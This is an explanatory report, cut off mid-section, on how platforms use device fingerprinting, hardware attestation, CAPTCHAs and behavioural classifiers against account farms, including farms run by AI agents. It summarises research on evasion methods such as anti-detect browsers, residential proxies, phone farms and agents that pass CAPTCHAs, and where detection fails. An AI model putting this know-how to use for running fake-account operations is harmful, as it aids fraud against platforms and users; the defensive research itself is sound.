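# Device fingerprinting and hardware attestation against AI-run account farms

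## What does an account farm need, and what do platforms check?

An account farm is an operation that creates and runs many accounts on an online service while passing them off as separate people. Social networks, email providers, shops and payment services try to keep such accounts out, partly by examining the phone or computer used for each sign-up. Device fingerprinting is a way to guess which device is in use from many small traits, such as screen size and installed fonts. In hardware attestation, a chip in the device signs a statement about the device. Both methods predate AI agents, which are language-model programs that can now operate a browser or phone to carry out a task. Farm operators could use these agents in place of hired workers.

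Meta (2026) reports acting against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and estimates that about 5% of the platform's daily active users were still fake. TikTok removed 86.3 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to the business outlet B360 Nepal. Both counts include farmed accounts and one-off fakes that individuals make for themselves.

### What the accounts are for

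Much of the demand comes from scammers. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts in 2025 for links to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A single gift-card fraud, described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), used more than 500,000 accounts and Pages to post AI-generated bait in Facebook groups. The scammers told anyone who responded that they had won a prize, and then that they had to pay a fee to get it.

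Other customers want to make something look popular. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, an annual test for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought likes, comments, shares and views for posts they had made up. They traced roughly 100,000 of these to 30,011 fake accounts. Elsewhere, such accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and ordinary commerce, though the political part has grown every year. Covert advertising works in a similar way. Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked* describes Doublespeed, a startup whose AI-generated accounts promoted products, often without saying that the posts were advertisements.

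Bonus abuse is simpler. A shop or betting site offers a reward to each new customer, and the farm operator uses accounts that pose as new customers to collect it many times. Sardine, a company that sells fraud detection, lists bonus abuse as a use of farmed accounts, along with moving stolen money.

Some political influence operations need far fewer accounts, but better ones. An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 had a tier of invented "creators", including fake political scientists, and a second tier of accounts that spread the creators' posts. An operator like that can spend much more on each persona than someone collecting small sign-up bonuses, so the same check may make bonus farming unprofitable but barely affect an influence operation.

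The maker of an account and its eventual user are often different people. Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that a script had produced in bursts and that then sat nearly idle. Meta thinks somebody was storing them until they looked old enough to trust, probably to sell them, although it could not rule out that one operator was both making and using them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of sites that sell accounts, found clearly higher prices for "aged" ones. A check at sign-up covers only the maker, and the buyer may start using the account months later on another device in another country.

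### What each account needs

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) divides a scam into stages. In the first, scammers obtain devices, internet access, domains and means of payment. Accounts come later. A single account needs four things, and platforms have separate checks for each.

| What the account needs | What platforms check |
|---|---|
| A phone number or email address | SMS verification (a code sent to the number), caps on accounts per number, blocklists of throwaway email domains |
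| An internet address | Who owns the address, and how many sign-ups come from the same block |
| A device or browser profile | Device fingerprint, hardware attestation, per-device limit (a cap on accounts or actions for one physical device) |
| Someone or something to operate it | Puzzles such as CAPTCHAs, speed of form-filling, behaviour after sign-up |

Researchers at the University of Cambridge regard the phone number as the trade's main bottleneck, since farms can copy nearly everything else but must obtain working numbers. Services also limit how many accounts can share a number. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) reports that Google allowed two accounts per number and Amazon required a different number for each account. Farm operators respond by getting numbers in bulk. According to Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices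 in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026), officers in Riga found 150 SIM boxes, machines that hold many SIM cards at once, with about 4,450 active cards. At two accounts per number, those cards could support about 8,900 accounts on one service without being replaced. Fake accounts also use shared disposable numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that messages tied to fake accounts on such numbers had risen from thousands a year to millions since 2018, and that Google and Facebook were among the services still sending codes to them.

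Email is a weaker check because one fake mailbox can be used to sign up for dozens of other services. The identity company Okta describes a Vietnamese group that created and sold 750 million fraudulent Outlook and Hotmail accounts.

Internet addresses come in blocks, and a platform can look up who owns each block, so it can easily refuse a thousand new accounts from one data centre. Farm operators can avoid this with a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through home internet connections so that it looks like a household's. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer's traffic crosses the provider's network and exits through a device in somebody's home.

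People whose home connections are used this way often don't know it. Google (2026) explains that home devices join these networks either because they had malware on them before purchase or because the owner installed an app with hidden proxy code. Google put one network at 2 million devices or more, and in one week of June 2026 it saw 316 groups of attackers using what it suspected were that network's exits. The security journalist Krebs (2026) reported in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Google and its partners broke up another network in November, built on television boxes that shipped with the malware. A home IP address is therefore now poor evidence that traffic comes from the people who live there, and platforms may flag the family's own traffic as suspicious.

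Many proxies answer the basic connection request (TCP) at the home device but pass the encryption handshake (TLS) along to the customer's machine, which may be on another continent. The TLS reply then takes noticeably longer than the TCP reply, and the difference is often large enough to identify the proxy.

Finally, a person or a program has to fill in the sign-up form. Impossibly fast typing reveals a script, and DomainTools lists it among the signs defenders should look for. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built an automated sign-up pipeline that worked on four of the seven platforms they tried. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately, although Bluesky had not obstructed accounts the team made by hand. VKontakte, a Russian network, registers users only through its phone app, which the team could not automate within the test, even though their pipeline had handled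 CAPTCHAs on other sites.

Account farms can still hire people to sign up. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) found campaigns on a crowdwork site that paid workers to open accounts and hand them over, including one for 2,190 accounts. A real person opens each account on their own device and home connection, so no device check will flag it, and neither will a method that looks for one creator behind many accounts. AI agents could do this work without wages, but as of August 2026, Meta had not yet seen attackers use them extensively at scale.

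### Traits and signatures

The remaining need is the device, which the two methods in this report's title check differently. A device fingerprint is a set of browser, device and network traits that together help recognise a device. When someone opens a sign-up page, code on the page reads values such as the screen size, time zone, fonts and graphics hardware, and the platform compares the combination with those it has seen before. Although thousands of people may share any one value, far fewer share the whole combination. The platform can then check whether the device has already opened dozens of accounts, and whether the values are consistent, since a browser that reports itself as a phone shouldn't have a desktop graphics card. Both results are inferences, so the platform can mistake two people with the same new phone for one person, or one person with a changed setup for two.

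Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the maker places in a protected part of the device, where ordinary software cannot read it. To check a device, the platform sends a fresh random number. The protected hardware signs a statement containing that number and facts about the device, such as whether it runs the maker's approved software. Including the number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The verifier then follows the certificate chain, the series of signatures that links the key to a maker it trusts, and the platform receives a verdict such as "genuine certified device". The platform therefore doesn't have to infer from the device's traits whether it is genuine. If the key is still secret and the signature scheme is sound, the statement came from real hardware, but it contains no information about who is using the phone or why.

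### Three kinds of operator

How much either method achieves depends heavily on what the farm runs on.

*Scripts on servers* are the cheapest to run. The program sends the sign-up data directly or drives a stripped-down browser, without a phone. Fingerprinting works well against these scripts because the device traits are missing or identical across thousands of sign-ups. Attestation works even better because a script has no attestation key of its own.

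*Real browsers posing as many devices* are harder to detect. The operator uses an anti-detect browser, which shows a different device fingerprint for each profile, so one computer looks like many. This category also includes rented virtual phones, which run as software in a data centre and which the trade publication PPC Land describes as part of the same market. A fingerprint check has to detect false fingerprints, usually by finding values that contradict one another. It will also flag some legitimate users. Sardine concedes that an emulated phone doesn't always mean farming, and app developers use them every day. Faking the fingerprint doesn't defeat attestation, because fifty browser profiles on one computer still have only that computer's hardware to attest to them.

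*Phone farms* instead use racks of real phones. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Report* describes a phone farm kit that the company's researchers bought and took apart. These kits come with AI interfaces that run the phones. Because each handset is real, its fingerprint is accurate and its attestation is valid. The only thing wrong is the number of accounts on it, so the useful check is to count accounts per device. In the gift-card network that Meta removed, a small number of devices were connected to a disproportionately large number of accounts.

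A success rate against scripts is therefore very weak evidence about phone racks, and a study that doesn't specify which kind of farm it tested is hard to use.

### How many blocked people are honest?

A check with low error rates can still produce many false positives, meaning honest users whom it wrongly flags or blocks. If 5% of 1,000,000 sign-ups are fake, a check that blocks 95% of fake sign-ups and 1% of honest ones will block 47,500 of the 50,000 fakes and 9,500 of the 950,000 honest users. One in six of the 57,000 blocked sign-ups is therefore honest.

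The general formula, with *p* for the share of fakes, *d* for the share of fakes caught and *f* for the share of honest users flagged, is:

honest share of those blocked = (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. If only 1% of sign-ups are fake, the same check blocks 9,900 honest people and 9,500 fakes, so just over half of those it blocks are honest. If 20% are fake, the honest share of blocked sign-ups drops to 4%. The same check can therefore block mostly fakes during an attack and mostly honest people in a quiet week. To bring the honest share down to 1% when 5% of sign-ups are fake, as in the original example, the platform would have to flag only about one honest user in 2,000.

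The 5% matches Meta's estimate for Facebook, but that estimate covers active users, after Meta has already removed a great many fakes. The share among sign-up attempts is probably higher, which would make one in six too pessimistic for Facebook. As a rough comparison, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement, the share of actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. That is about one mistake in eleven or twelve across all types of enforcement, of which sign-up checks are only a part.

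The example leaves out retries. If each attempt by a farm operator had an independent 5% chance of success, 40% of the fake accounts would get through within ten tries. Retrying is less likely to help an honest person whose unusual phone set off the check, because they will usually still have the same phone. But at a 5% success rate, the operator needs an average of 20 attempts per account, so if each attempt uses up a phone number, the check multiplies the operator's spending on numbers by 20.

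### What "holding up" could mean

Nothing has stopped account farms so far, so by the strictest standard, platforms' checks have not held up. Microsoft sued the Vietnamese group with the 750 million accounts in December 2023, but the group re-formed and Microsoft sued again in July 2024. When Google cut off one residential proxy network, its operators bought capacity from competitors and carried on as resellers. Platforms have become better at removing fake accounts afterwards. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that 50.4% of the fake accounts were gone five weeks after their purchases, up from 13% the year before. Removal ranged from 96% on VKontakte to 4% on TikTok, and on average about half the accounts still worked.

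A more modest standard is that a fake account should cost more to make than it will earn. Whether checks meet this standard can depend on the farm's customer. Adding a dollar to the cost of each account could put a farm that collects two-dollar bonuses out of business, but it would make little difference to a state-backed influence operation. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret higher market prices for fake accounts partly as a sign of stronger defences, so price can serve as an indirect measure of how well a platform's checks work.

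The third standard is size. A farm may survive and even make money, yet be unable to grow beyond what its stock of phones allows. With a limit of three accounts per device, the 575,000 accounts from Pakistan would have needed nearly 192,000 phones. Such caps limit phone farms, which pass every other device check because their phones are genuine, and would limit them just as much if AI agents did all the typing. The caps work only if the platform can recognise a returning phone, and they restrict a large family sharing one handset much as they restrict a farm.

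## How well does fingerprinting recognise a device that tries to hide?

Commercial fingerprinting services are good at recognising ordinary visitors' returning devices, even after some browser traits have changed. But a farm operator can change many traits at once, so platforms now also check whether the traits contradict one another. In a test on half a million purchased bot visits, 23% to 29% still got through with such checks in place.

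### Reading and comparing the traits

Before a page loads, the browser opens an encrypted (TLS) connection by sending an unencrypted greeting that lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and extensions it supports. The contents and their order depend on the software, so a script usually sends a different greeting from Chrome. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) uses JA4, a common tool that condenses the greeting into a short code. Everyone with the same version of a browser sends much the same greeting, so a JA4 code is nearly useless for picking out one device, but it is good at exposing a program that is labelled as Chrome and doesn't connect the way Chrome does.

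The browser then requests the page, sending headers, which are short text fields that give the browser's name and version, the operating system and the user's preferred languages. Once the page loads, its code can read the screen size, colour depth, time zone, number of processor cores and number of fingers the touchscreen can register. The code can also have the browser draw a hidden picture on a "canvas" and read back the pixels, which vary slightly with the graphics hardware and software. It can measure the width of a line of text in a particular font to check whether that font is installed.

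*Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting* (Luo, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) examines what eight popular services collect. Six of them send the traits to their own servers. The researchers could read the traffic of four, which collected between 65 and 132 traits from each visitor. Some services shorten a bulky trait, such as the canvas picture, into a code before sending it. That saves data, but the service never receives the picture and so can't check it for signs of tampering.

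The simplest way to combine the traits is to run them through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code. Visits with identical traits produce the same code, but changing any one trait produces an unrelated code. A platform that stores only these codes can therefore find only exact matches. A service that stores the traits themselves can compare visits trait by trait and tolerate differences that ordinary use produces, such as a newer browser version or a resized window.

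### How many browsers share a fingerprint?

Some traits narrow the search much more than others. The usual measure is surprisal, in bits:

surprisal = −log₂(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of browsers that have the value. A value shared by half of all browsers has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further bit halves the number of browsers that could match.

Suppose a visitor's time zone is common to 1 in 8 browsers, their screen size to 1 in 32 and their canvas picture to 1 in 1,024. The surprisals are 3, 5 and 10 bits. If the traits are independent, the bits add up to 18, so one browser in 2¹⁸, or 262,144, has all three values. Among 100 million browsers, about 381 would still match. Singling out one of the 100 million takes about 26.6 bits, over 8 more than these traits provide. If a platform allowed three accounts per fingerprint, the first three people to sign up would use up the limit for all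 381 browsers.

Real traits aren't independent. The screen size and the canvas picture both depend on the model of the device, so someone who knows the first can partly predict the second. The surprisal of two traits together is therefore:

surprisal(*a* and *b*) = −log₂ *p*(*a*) − log₂ *p*(*b* given *a*)

Suppose 1 in 64 browsers with this visitor's screen size has the same canvas picture, rather than 1 in 1,024. The picture then adds 6 bits instead of 10, the total falls to 14 bits, and about 6,100 browsers match. Such overlap is common. According to Luo and colleagues' review of earlier work, *Assessing Web Fingerprinting Risk* (Bacis, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) found that many of the traits websites see are highly correlated.

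In the same review, the share of browsers with a unique fingerprint ranges from 33% to 90%, depending on how many traits the researchers read and whose browsers they sampled. Fingerprints are more likely to look unique in small samples. The 18-bit fingerprint above would usually look unique in a study of 100,000 people, where the expected number of matches is 0.4, but hundreds of browsers on a large platform would share it. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, 2024) collected browser traits from 8,400 people in the United States and found that older and lower-income users were at greater risk of being identified by their fingerprints.

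Fingerprints also change. *FP-STALKER* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) found that 45% of them were different after a day, so a platform that required exact matches would fail to recognise almost half its returning visitors the next day. The paper's matching algorithm allowed for gradual change and followed many users for more than 50 days. But looser matching is also more likely to mistake two people's similar computers for the same device. If a platform limits accounts per device, that mistake blocks an honest customer, while failing to match a changed fingerprint lets a farm operator's old computer pass as a new one.

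### A commercial service put to the test

Luo and colleagues at the University of California San Diego and Mozilla studied how a real product strikes this balance. They became paying customers of Fingerprint, the company behind the most widely used commercial service, and put its code on their own website. They then visited the site with a browser whose reported traits they controlled. For each visit, the service returned an identifier showing who it took the visitor to be and a score for how improbable the traits looked.

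One experiment used 2,000 visits with synthetic but realistic fingerprints, 1,000 for Chrome on a Mac and 1,000 for Chrome on Windows. The company's free library, which hashes the traits inside the browser, gave each fingerprint a different code. The paid service gave a unique identifier to only 667 of the Mac fingerprints and 762 of the Windows ones. The rest shared an identifier with at least one other, most often in pairs.

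The paid service's merges don't necessarily make it worse than the free one. The pairs it merged mostly differed in screen dimensions or in browser or operating system version, all of which can change on one computer within a week, and they almost always matched on hardware traits that change less often. The service seems designed to risk confusing two similar computers rather than lose track of one. How often it confuses them is unknown because the fingerprints were synthetic, not taken from real devices.

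The team then changed 26 traits one at a time, clearing the cookies between visits. In 13 cases the free library reported a new visitor, while the paid service still recognised the old one. Five other changes produced a new identifier with a warning of tampering or automation, and the remaining eight produced a new identifier without a warning. Several traits that earlier research had ranked among the most identifying, including the canvas picture, made no difference when changed alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that privacy tools alter those traits so often that the service now discounts them.

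Cookies outweighed everything else. The service stores two of them for up to a year, and when the team left them in place, it returned the same identifier even after they changed browser, operating system and internet address, though it flagged the visit as tampering. When the visitor moved to a distant internet address, three more traits became enough to produce a new identifier, but moving within the same block of 256 neighbouring addresses had no effect. The service also tolerated more differences when it detected private browsing, and it usually recognised a visitor who had just switched to that mode.

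Much apparent device recognition therefore relies on cookies and IP addresses, with the fingerprint covering the gaps. That works for people who don't try to avoid it, but farm operators deliberately keep each account's cookies separate and can rent residential proxies for fresh home IP addresses. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how well the service works against these operators. They examined a single vendor, and didn't change several traits at once, wait between visits or test phones.

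### From "which device?" to "do these traits fit together?"

Anti-detect browsers are designed to prevent recognition by giving each profile its own cookies and false fingerprint. Fingerprint's *How to detect anti-detect browsers* (2026) advises customers to assume that an operator can fake any single trait, and to check whether the traits are consistent with each other.

Detecting a false fingerprint is easier for a platform than recognising a device. Recognition requires enough reliable traits to separate one device from millions of others, while a single contradiction is enough to reveal a false fingerprint. A person who alters one trait to avoid tracking gains some privacy even if the rest stay the same, but a bot that does so may give itself away through the other traits. A contradiction can show that a browser is misreporting itself, but not whether the same operator was behind fifty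 other sign-ups.

*Him of Many Faces*, a study by Wu, Sun and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2023, analysed 36 billion requests made to 14 commercial sites between January and June 2021. The researchers worked with F5, a security company that protects large websites, and F5's system classed 42.5% of the requests as bots or fraud. Of the roughly 1.67 billion distinct fingerprints in the requests, 90.3% appeared only in legitimate traffic, 8.1% only in malicious traffic and 1.6% in both.

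The 1.6% overlap understates how hard it is to tell attackers apart, because most of the fingerprints in the total belong to honest users. About one in six of the attackers' fingerprints also appeared in honest traffic. For fake-account sign-ups, the kind of attack closest to account farming, the share was 38%. A site that blocked every fingerprint it had seen in a fake sign-up would therefore have blocked honest visitors too.

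Attackers also chose their tools to suit the job. In scraping, where the aim is to copy as many pages as possible, 93% of requests came from simple scripts. Sign-ups split almost evenly between scripts and altered browsers, probably because each successful account matters more than speed. The fake accounts rarely lasted beyond their first use and typically had one fingerprint each. Honest customers' accounts averaged between 1.3 and 2.6 fingerprints on most of the sites, because people switch devices and update their software.

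These results all depend on F5's own labels, which came from a system that used device traits, including TLS fingerprints. An attacker who fooled the system was labelled an honest user, so the true overlap was probably larger. An outside review credited F5's product with cutting fake accounts by 92%, but it also used behaviour, address histories and human reviewers, so the reduction can't be attributed to fingerprints alone.

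### Counting contradictions

Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, avoided the labelling problem by buying bot traffic. They set up a honeysite, a website that exists only to record the visitors researchers send to it, and made a separate copy for each of 20 sellers, with a secret string in the address. The sellers all advertised realistic, undetectable visits. Between September and November 2023 the copies received 507,080 requests. Only the researchers and the sellers knew the strings, so every request came from a bot.

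Two commercial detectors checked each visit. DataDome, which has an advertised accuracy of 99%, caught 55.4% of the requests, and BotD, which has an advertised accuracy of 99.5%, caught 47.1%. DataDome missed 2.6% of the visits from one bot seller and 97% of those from another, so the detection rate a platform sees would depend on which bots target it.

Many of the visits that got through reported implausible details. Real iPhones come in 12 screen resolutions, but visitors claiming to be iPhones reported 83. One seller promised European traffic, and 99.8% of its visits came from internet addresses in the right time zones, but only 56% of the browsers reported a matching time zone. Some visits with the same cookie, and so from the same device, reported different kinds of processor.

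Venugopalan and colleagues turned such cases into rules. Their program compared pairs of related traits and looked for values of one that appeared with too many values of the other, since a real device model has only a few possible configurations. It then picked out the impossible combinations, and the team applied each one as a filter to the visits that the detectors had missed.

| Checks in use | DataDome caught | BotD caught |
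|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 55.4% | 47.1% |
| With contradictions between visits | 56.5% | 48.1% |
| With contradictions within one visit | 76.0% | 70.3% |
| With both | 76.9% | 70.9% |

The rules cut missed bots by 48% for DataDome and 45% for BotD, and almost all of the gain came from detecting contradictions within a single visit. Comparing visits over time helped little. It also depends on a cookie or an address to link the visits, a weakness it shares with device recognition.

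To estimate false positives, Venugopalan and colleagues gave another copy of the site to students at their university. The rules flagged about 70 of the 2,206 requests (3.16%), probably because some students were experimenting with tools that change the browser's reported name. At that error rate, if 5% of sign-ups were fake and the combined system caught 76.9% of them, about 44% of the flagged sign-ups would be honest, even before counting DataDome's own mistakes. The researchers recommend showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, which is sensible given those numbers.

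The bots in this test, meant to inflate advertising views, had an easier task than a farm operator's because they only had to load a page, not sign up for an account. They were also cheap traffic from an open marketplace. Operators who spend more on each account could presumably avoid the crudest contradictions, and the team concedes that a bot whose altered traits all agreed would escape detection.

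### What later work changed

In *Browser Polygraph*, Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues (2024) built a system for a large financial company that compares a browser's internal features with those of the version it reports. They wanted to detect account takeover, in which a criminal logs in to somebody else's account, often through an anti-detect browser loaded with the victim's details. The company allowed them 100 milliseconds and one kilobyte of data per user. Collecting the features took about 6 milliseconds, and popular fingerprinting tools needed at least ten times as much data.

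Over four and a half months the system examined more than 205,000 sessions and flagged 897. Within 72 hours, criminals had used 2% of the flagged sessions in a takeover, against 0.43% of all sessions. Flagged sessions were therefore almost five times as likely to be used in a takeover, which makes a flag useful for deciding whom to check further. But at these rates, the system flagged only about 18 of roughly 880 takeovers, or one in fifty. Many of the takeovers it missed may have involved ordinary browsers, which it wasn't designed to catch.

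Kalantari and colleagues also sorted 11 releases of anti-detect browsers by how they behaved. Nine left contradictions that the system could in principle detect. The other two rebuilt a matching browser environment for each profile, and the system can't catch those or a criminal who uses a genuine browser. The model needed retraining after about three months because new browser versions kept changing what a normal fingerprint looked like.

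Other researchers looked for traits that are harder to falsify. Guri and Fibert (2025), in *Browser Fingerprinting Using WebAssembly*, used small differences in how browsers run WebAssembly, a low-level programming language. Their method could tell Chrome from Edge, which share most of their code, even when the browser reported a false name, with a false-positive rate under 1%.

Vendors have supplemented hand-written rules with statistical models, which can flag a fingerprint that contains no contradiction but describes a computer almost nobody owns. Fingerprint's *Catching fraud that was designed to blend into real traffic* reports that after a model update, the company identified 6.4% of traffic as anti-detect browsers, up from 2.1%. Its other systems had already flagged a good part of the extra traffic as anomalous. The company gives no error rate with these figures, so an outsider can't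 tell how much of the increase comes from better detection and how much from wrongly flagging honest people with unusual setups. Fingerprint mentions corporate networks and accessibility tools as legitimate sources of odd-looking traffic.

Checks now also compare traits across layers, such as the JA4 code and the browser name in the headers. Fayolle and colleagues collected network, header and browser traits from 12 automation tools, about half of them AI agents, and found that features meant to hide automation often made the tools easier to detect. Each additional falsified trait can create a mismatch between layers. Their sample of honest traffic came from their own machines, so the study gives better evidence of how bots differ from one another than of how many real users would look like bots.

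Websites don't necessarily use all these techniques. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser setups. 46% of the sites looked for properties that exist only in automated browsers, but many apparently didn't act on the result. Sites blocked 15% of visits from a browser running without a visible window, compared with 7% for the other setups. When only the windowless browser was blocked, the request headers alone were responsible in three-quarters of cases. Blocking also depended on the hosting company, with a rate of 37% for sites behind Cloudflare and between 0% and 16% for providers that don't turn on bot detection by default. Success against advanced techniques in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to what an average website stops.

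### When browsers stop revealing traits

While defenders were adding checks, browser makers removed the traits those checks relied on. They did this to stop advertisers and others from tracking people who had refused cookies, but a platform's security code runs in the same browser and receives the same altered values.

Mozilla has published the most detailed figures. Firefox now reports standard values for traits such as the number of processor cores, the screen size and the number of touch points. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that this cut the share of users who look unique to fingerprinting code from roughly 35% to 20%. The protections first applied only in private windows and strict mode (Mozilla, *Firefox expands fingerprint protections*). Firefox 151 extended default protection to the canvas, touch points and available screen size, and Mozilla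 expects this to reduce the share of unique users on Macs by more than a further 20% (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2*, 2026).

If every Firefox user reports the same value for a trait, that value has a surprisal of zero among them. In the earlier example, losing the canvas picture would remove 10 of the 18 bits and raise the number of matching browsers from 381 to about 390,000, too many for any sensible per-device limit.

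Other browsers add random noise instead. From iOS 26 onward, Safari by default adds noise to graphics and audio and varies some of the screen dimensions it reports, according to DataDome's *The End of Fingerprinting As We Know It* (2025). Brave slightly alters its canvas and audio results. Noise can make an honest browser look like one that somebody has tampered with. When Venugopalan and colleagues tested Brave, it kept its cookies but reported different hardware from one visit to the next, which triggered their rules against contradictions over time. Their rules also flagged every visit from Tor, a browser that hides the user's location, because its reported time zone didn't match its internet address. The rules produced no false positives for Safari, but the version tested predated the new noise, so that result may no longer hold.

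DataDome acknowledges that these changes make it harder to distinguish a sophisticated bot in a privacy-focused browser from a person using the same one. It now treats the affected traits as weak evidence and says its overall detection hasn't got worse, because it also uses mouse movements, clicks, request headers and the reputation of IP addresses. It offers no measurements to support this, and address reputation is a weak defence against residential proxies.

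Luo and colleagues tested several privacy tools against the commercial service and the free library. All of them fooled the library, but the commercial service still recognised Brave, and Firefox in strict mode, when they returned from the same internet address without cookies. A VPN, which changes the visitor's address, prevented this. Tor, and an optional Firefox setting that standardises many more traits, prevented it even without a VPN. The version of strict mode they tested altered the canvas, fonts and mathematical results, but not the core count and other steady hardware traits that the service relied on most. Firefox's newer protections cover some of those traits, so the service may do less well now.

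Chrome, with about 70% of the market by DataDome's estimate, hasn't followed the others, so most browsers in use still reveal the older traits. Defenders may also find replacements for those traits. Researchers have shown that tiny physical differences between chips can distinguish computers with identical hardware and software, and Venugopalan and colleagues note that an operator couldn't delete such an identifier the way they can delete a cookie. It would let a platform recognise one computer behind any number of profiles, but it would also let any website recognise an honest visitor who had cleared their cookies to avoid being recognised.

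## Can websites tell AI agents from people?

In 2026, three research teams trained classifiers that separated AI agents from people almost without error. However, their human samples were small, and none of the teams tested its classifier against an operator who adapted to it. Ready-made website defences did much worse. A newer scheme, in which agents sign their requests, helps sites admit honest agents but does little to detect the others.

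### What is new about an agent

Older bots either download a page's code without opening a browser or control a browser with a fixed script. That script breaks when the page changes or shows a puzzle the script's author didn't foresee.

An AI agent decides its steps as it goes. Its software sends the language model a screenshot of the page, the page's underlying structure, or both. The model picks an action, such as clicking or typing text, and the software carries it out and sends back the updated page. Because the model reads each page before acting, it can fill in an unfamiliar form from a one-sentence instruction.

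An AI agent's browser is usually Chrome or another Chromium-based browser, and it often runs on the user's own computer, with the agent either installed as an extension or built in. The device fingerprint is then the computer's real one, and the traffic leaves through the user's home connection. A check for contradictory traits finds little because nobody has falsified any. This advantage shrinks as a farm grows. Fifty agents on one computer share its fingerprint, so the operator has to buy more machines or go back to falsifying traits.

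Agents that run in a company's cloud are easier to spot by their internet addresses, but not always. Fayolle and colleagues found that two cloud services used residential proxies to spread their agents' visits across more than 30 network providers. An address-reputation service marked only 1% to 2% of those visits as data-centre traffic, compared with 88% for another cloud agent.

### Do CAPTCHAs still work?

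A CAPTCHA is a test that should be easy for people and hard for programs. Early ones showed distorted letters, and later ones used pictures, audio and small games. Machine learning could solve many of these before AI agents arrived, and bot operators paid workers to solve others. Many sites have therefore moved to versions that show most visitors no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors on signals such as cursor movement, cookies and device history, and Cloudflare's Turnstile inspects the browser in the background. Other defences, such as the free program Anubis, make the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page loads. Visiting a million pages then takes a lot of computing, but the calculation doesn't test whether the visitor is human.

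Fayolle and colleagues tested these defences on six agents and six older tools. They set up one unprotected honeysite and nine protected ones. Seven had a single type of defence, ranging from a file with a request that bots stay away to Cloudflare's free bot-blocking settings, and two combined several. To pass, a tool had to load the page and submit a form containing a code that changed on every visit, so it could not pass with an old copy of the page. They launched 1,449 visits in January and February 2026 and kept 1,383 for analysis.

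The CAPTCHAs and the calculation stopped all the simple downloaders. Scripted browsers did the calculation and passed reCAPTCHA v3, but got stuck whenever another CAPTCHA gave them a challenge. Two of the six agents, both running models from 2025, got past all nine set-ups. An open-source CAPTCHA called Prosopo stopped most of the others, sometimes because of a simple mistake. One agent found the right place to click but failed to click it, although the same agent passed when it ran on a different model. A defence that depends on such mistakes is unlikely to last.

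Cloudflare's free settings let through even downloaders that identified themselves as automated. The researchers think this was because one of the settings acts only on traffic from known data centres, while their visits came from university addresses with a good reputation. If they are right, a farm operator who uses residential proxies would probably get through as easily.

Combining several defences blocked most of the tools, but honest visitors would face all those challenges too. CAPTCHAs still keep out simple bots, but passing one is no longer good evidence that the visitor is a person. Some defenders now check the device instead. Google, for example, uses a QR-code challenge that relies on hardware attestation.

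### What typing and pointing give away

An agent that solves the puzzle still uses the page differently from a person. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) measured the difference on a honeysite with three tasks, which were booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers in 546 sessions. The site recorded 418 browser features, such as fonts and processor cores, and 50 behavioural features.

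The students' mouse pointers moved across the page in continuous paths, while the agents' pointers appeared where they were about to click. Agents scrolled in jumps, and most scrolled shorter distances than the students. Some agents pasted whole passages or filled in a field without pressing any keys. Those that typed usually left no more than about a hundredth of a second between keys. Students typed far more slowly and much less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.

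Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions to sort visitors into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people, and tested it on the rest. They report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of visits given a label that deserved it, and recall (*R*) is the share of visits deserving the label that received it:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

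Averaged over the classes, the classifier scored 0.82 with the browser features, 0.999 with behaviour, and 1 with both, where 1 means no mistakes.

The browser score is low mainly because three of the agents ran on the same computers and reported the same traits, so the classifier confused them with one another. None of the students shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, since the students used their own computers. An agent running on a student's laptop would have the same fingerprint as the student.

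Behaviour also takes time to observe. The classifier's score levelled off after about a minute of activity with both kinds of feature, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Someone could finish a short sign-up form before the classifier had enough data. A platform can keep monitoring after sign-up, but the account will already have been created.

Wang and colleagues also switched on Cloudflare's two free controls for AI bots, but six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. Cloudflare blocked the seventh, which is in its public directory of bots and so had probably identified itself. The researchers compare this result with their own classifier, which detected all seven. The comparison favors the classifier because it had trained on those same seven agents, whereas the free controls are mostly for bots that collect text for AI companies. The team didn't test Cloudflare's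 paid detection.

### Combining the layers

Fayolle and colleagues used only the network, header and browser traits that a site can collect from a single page visit. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, combined network evidence with behaviour. They ran six agents 30 times each through a set of test pages, one of which had a button that appeared only when the pointer rested on a panel. They compared the agents with 30 people and three conventional web crawlers.

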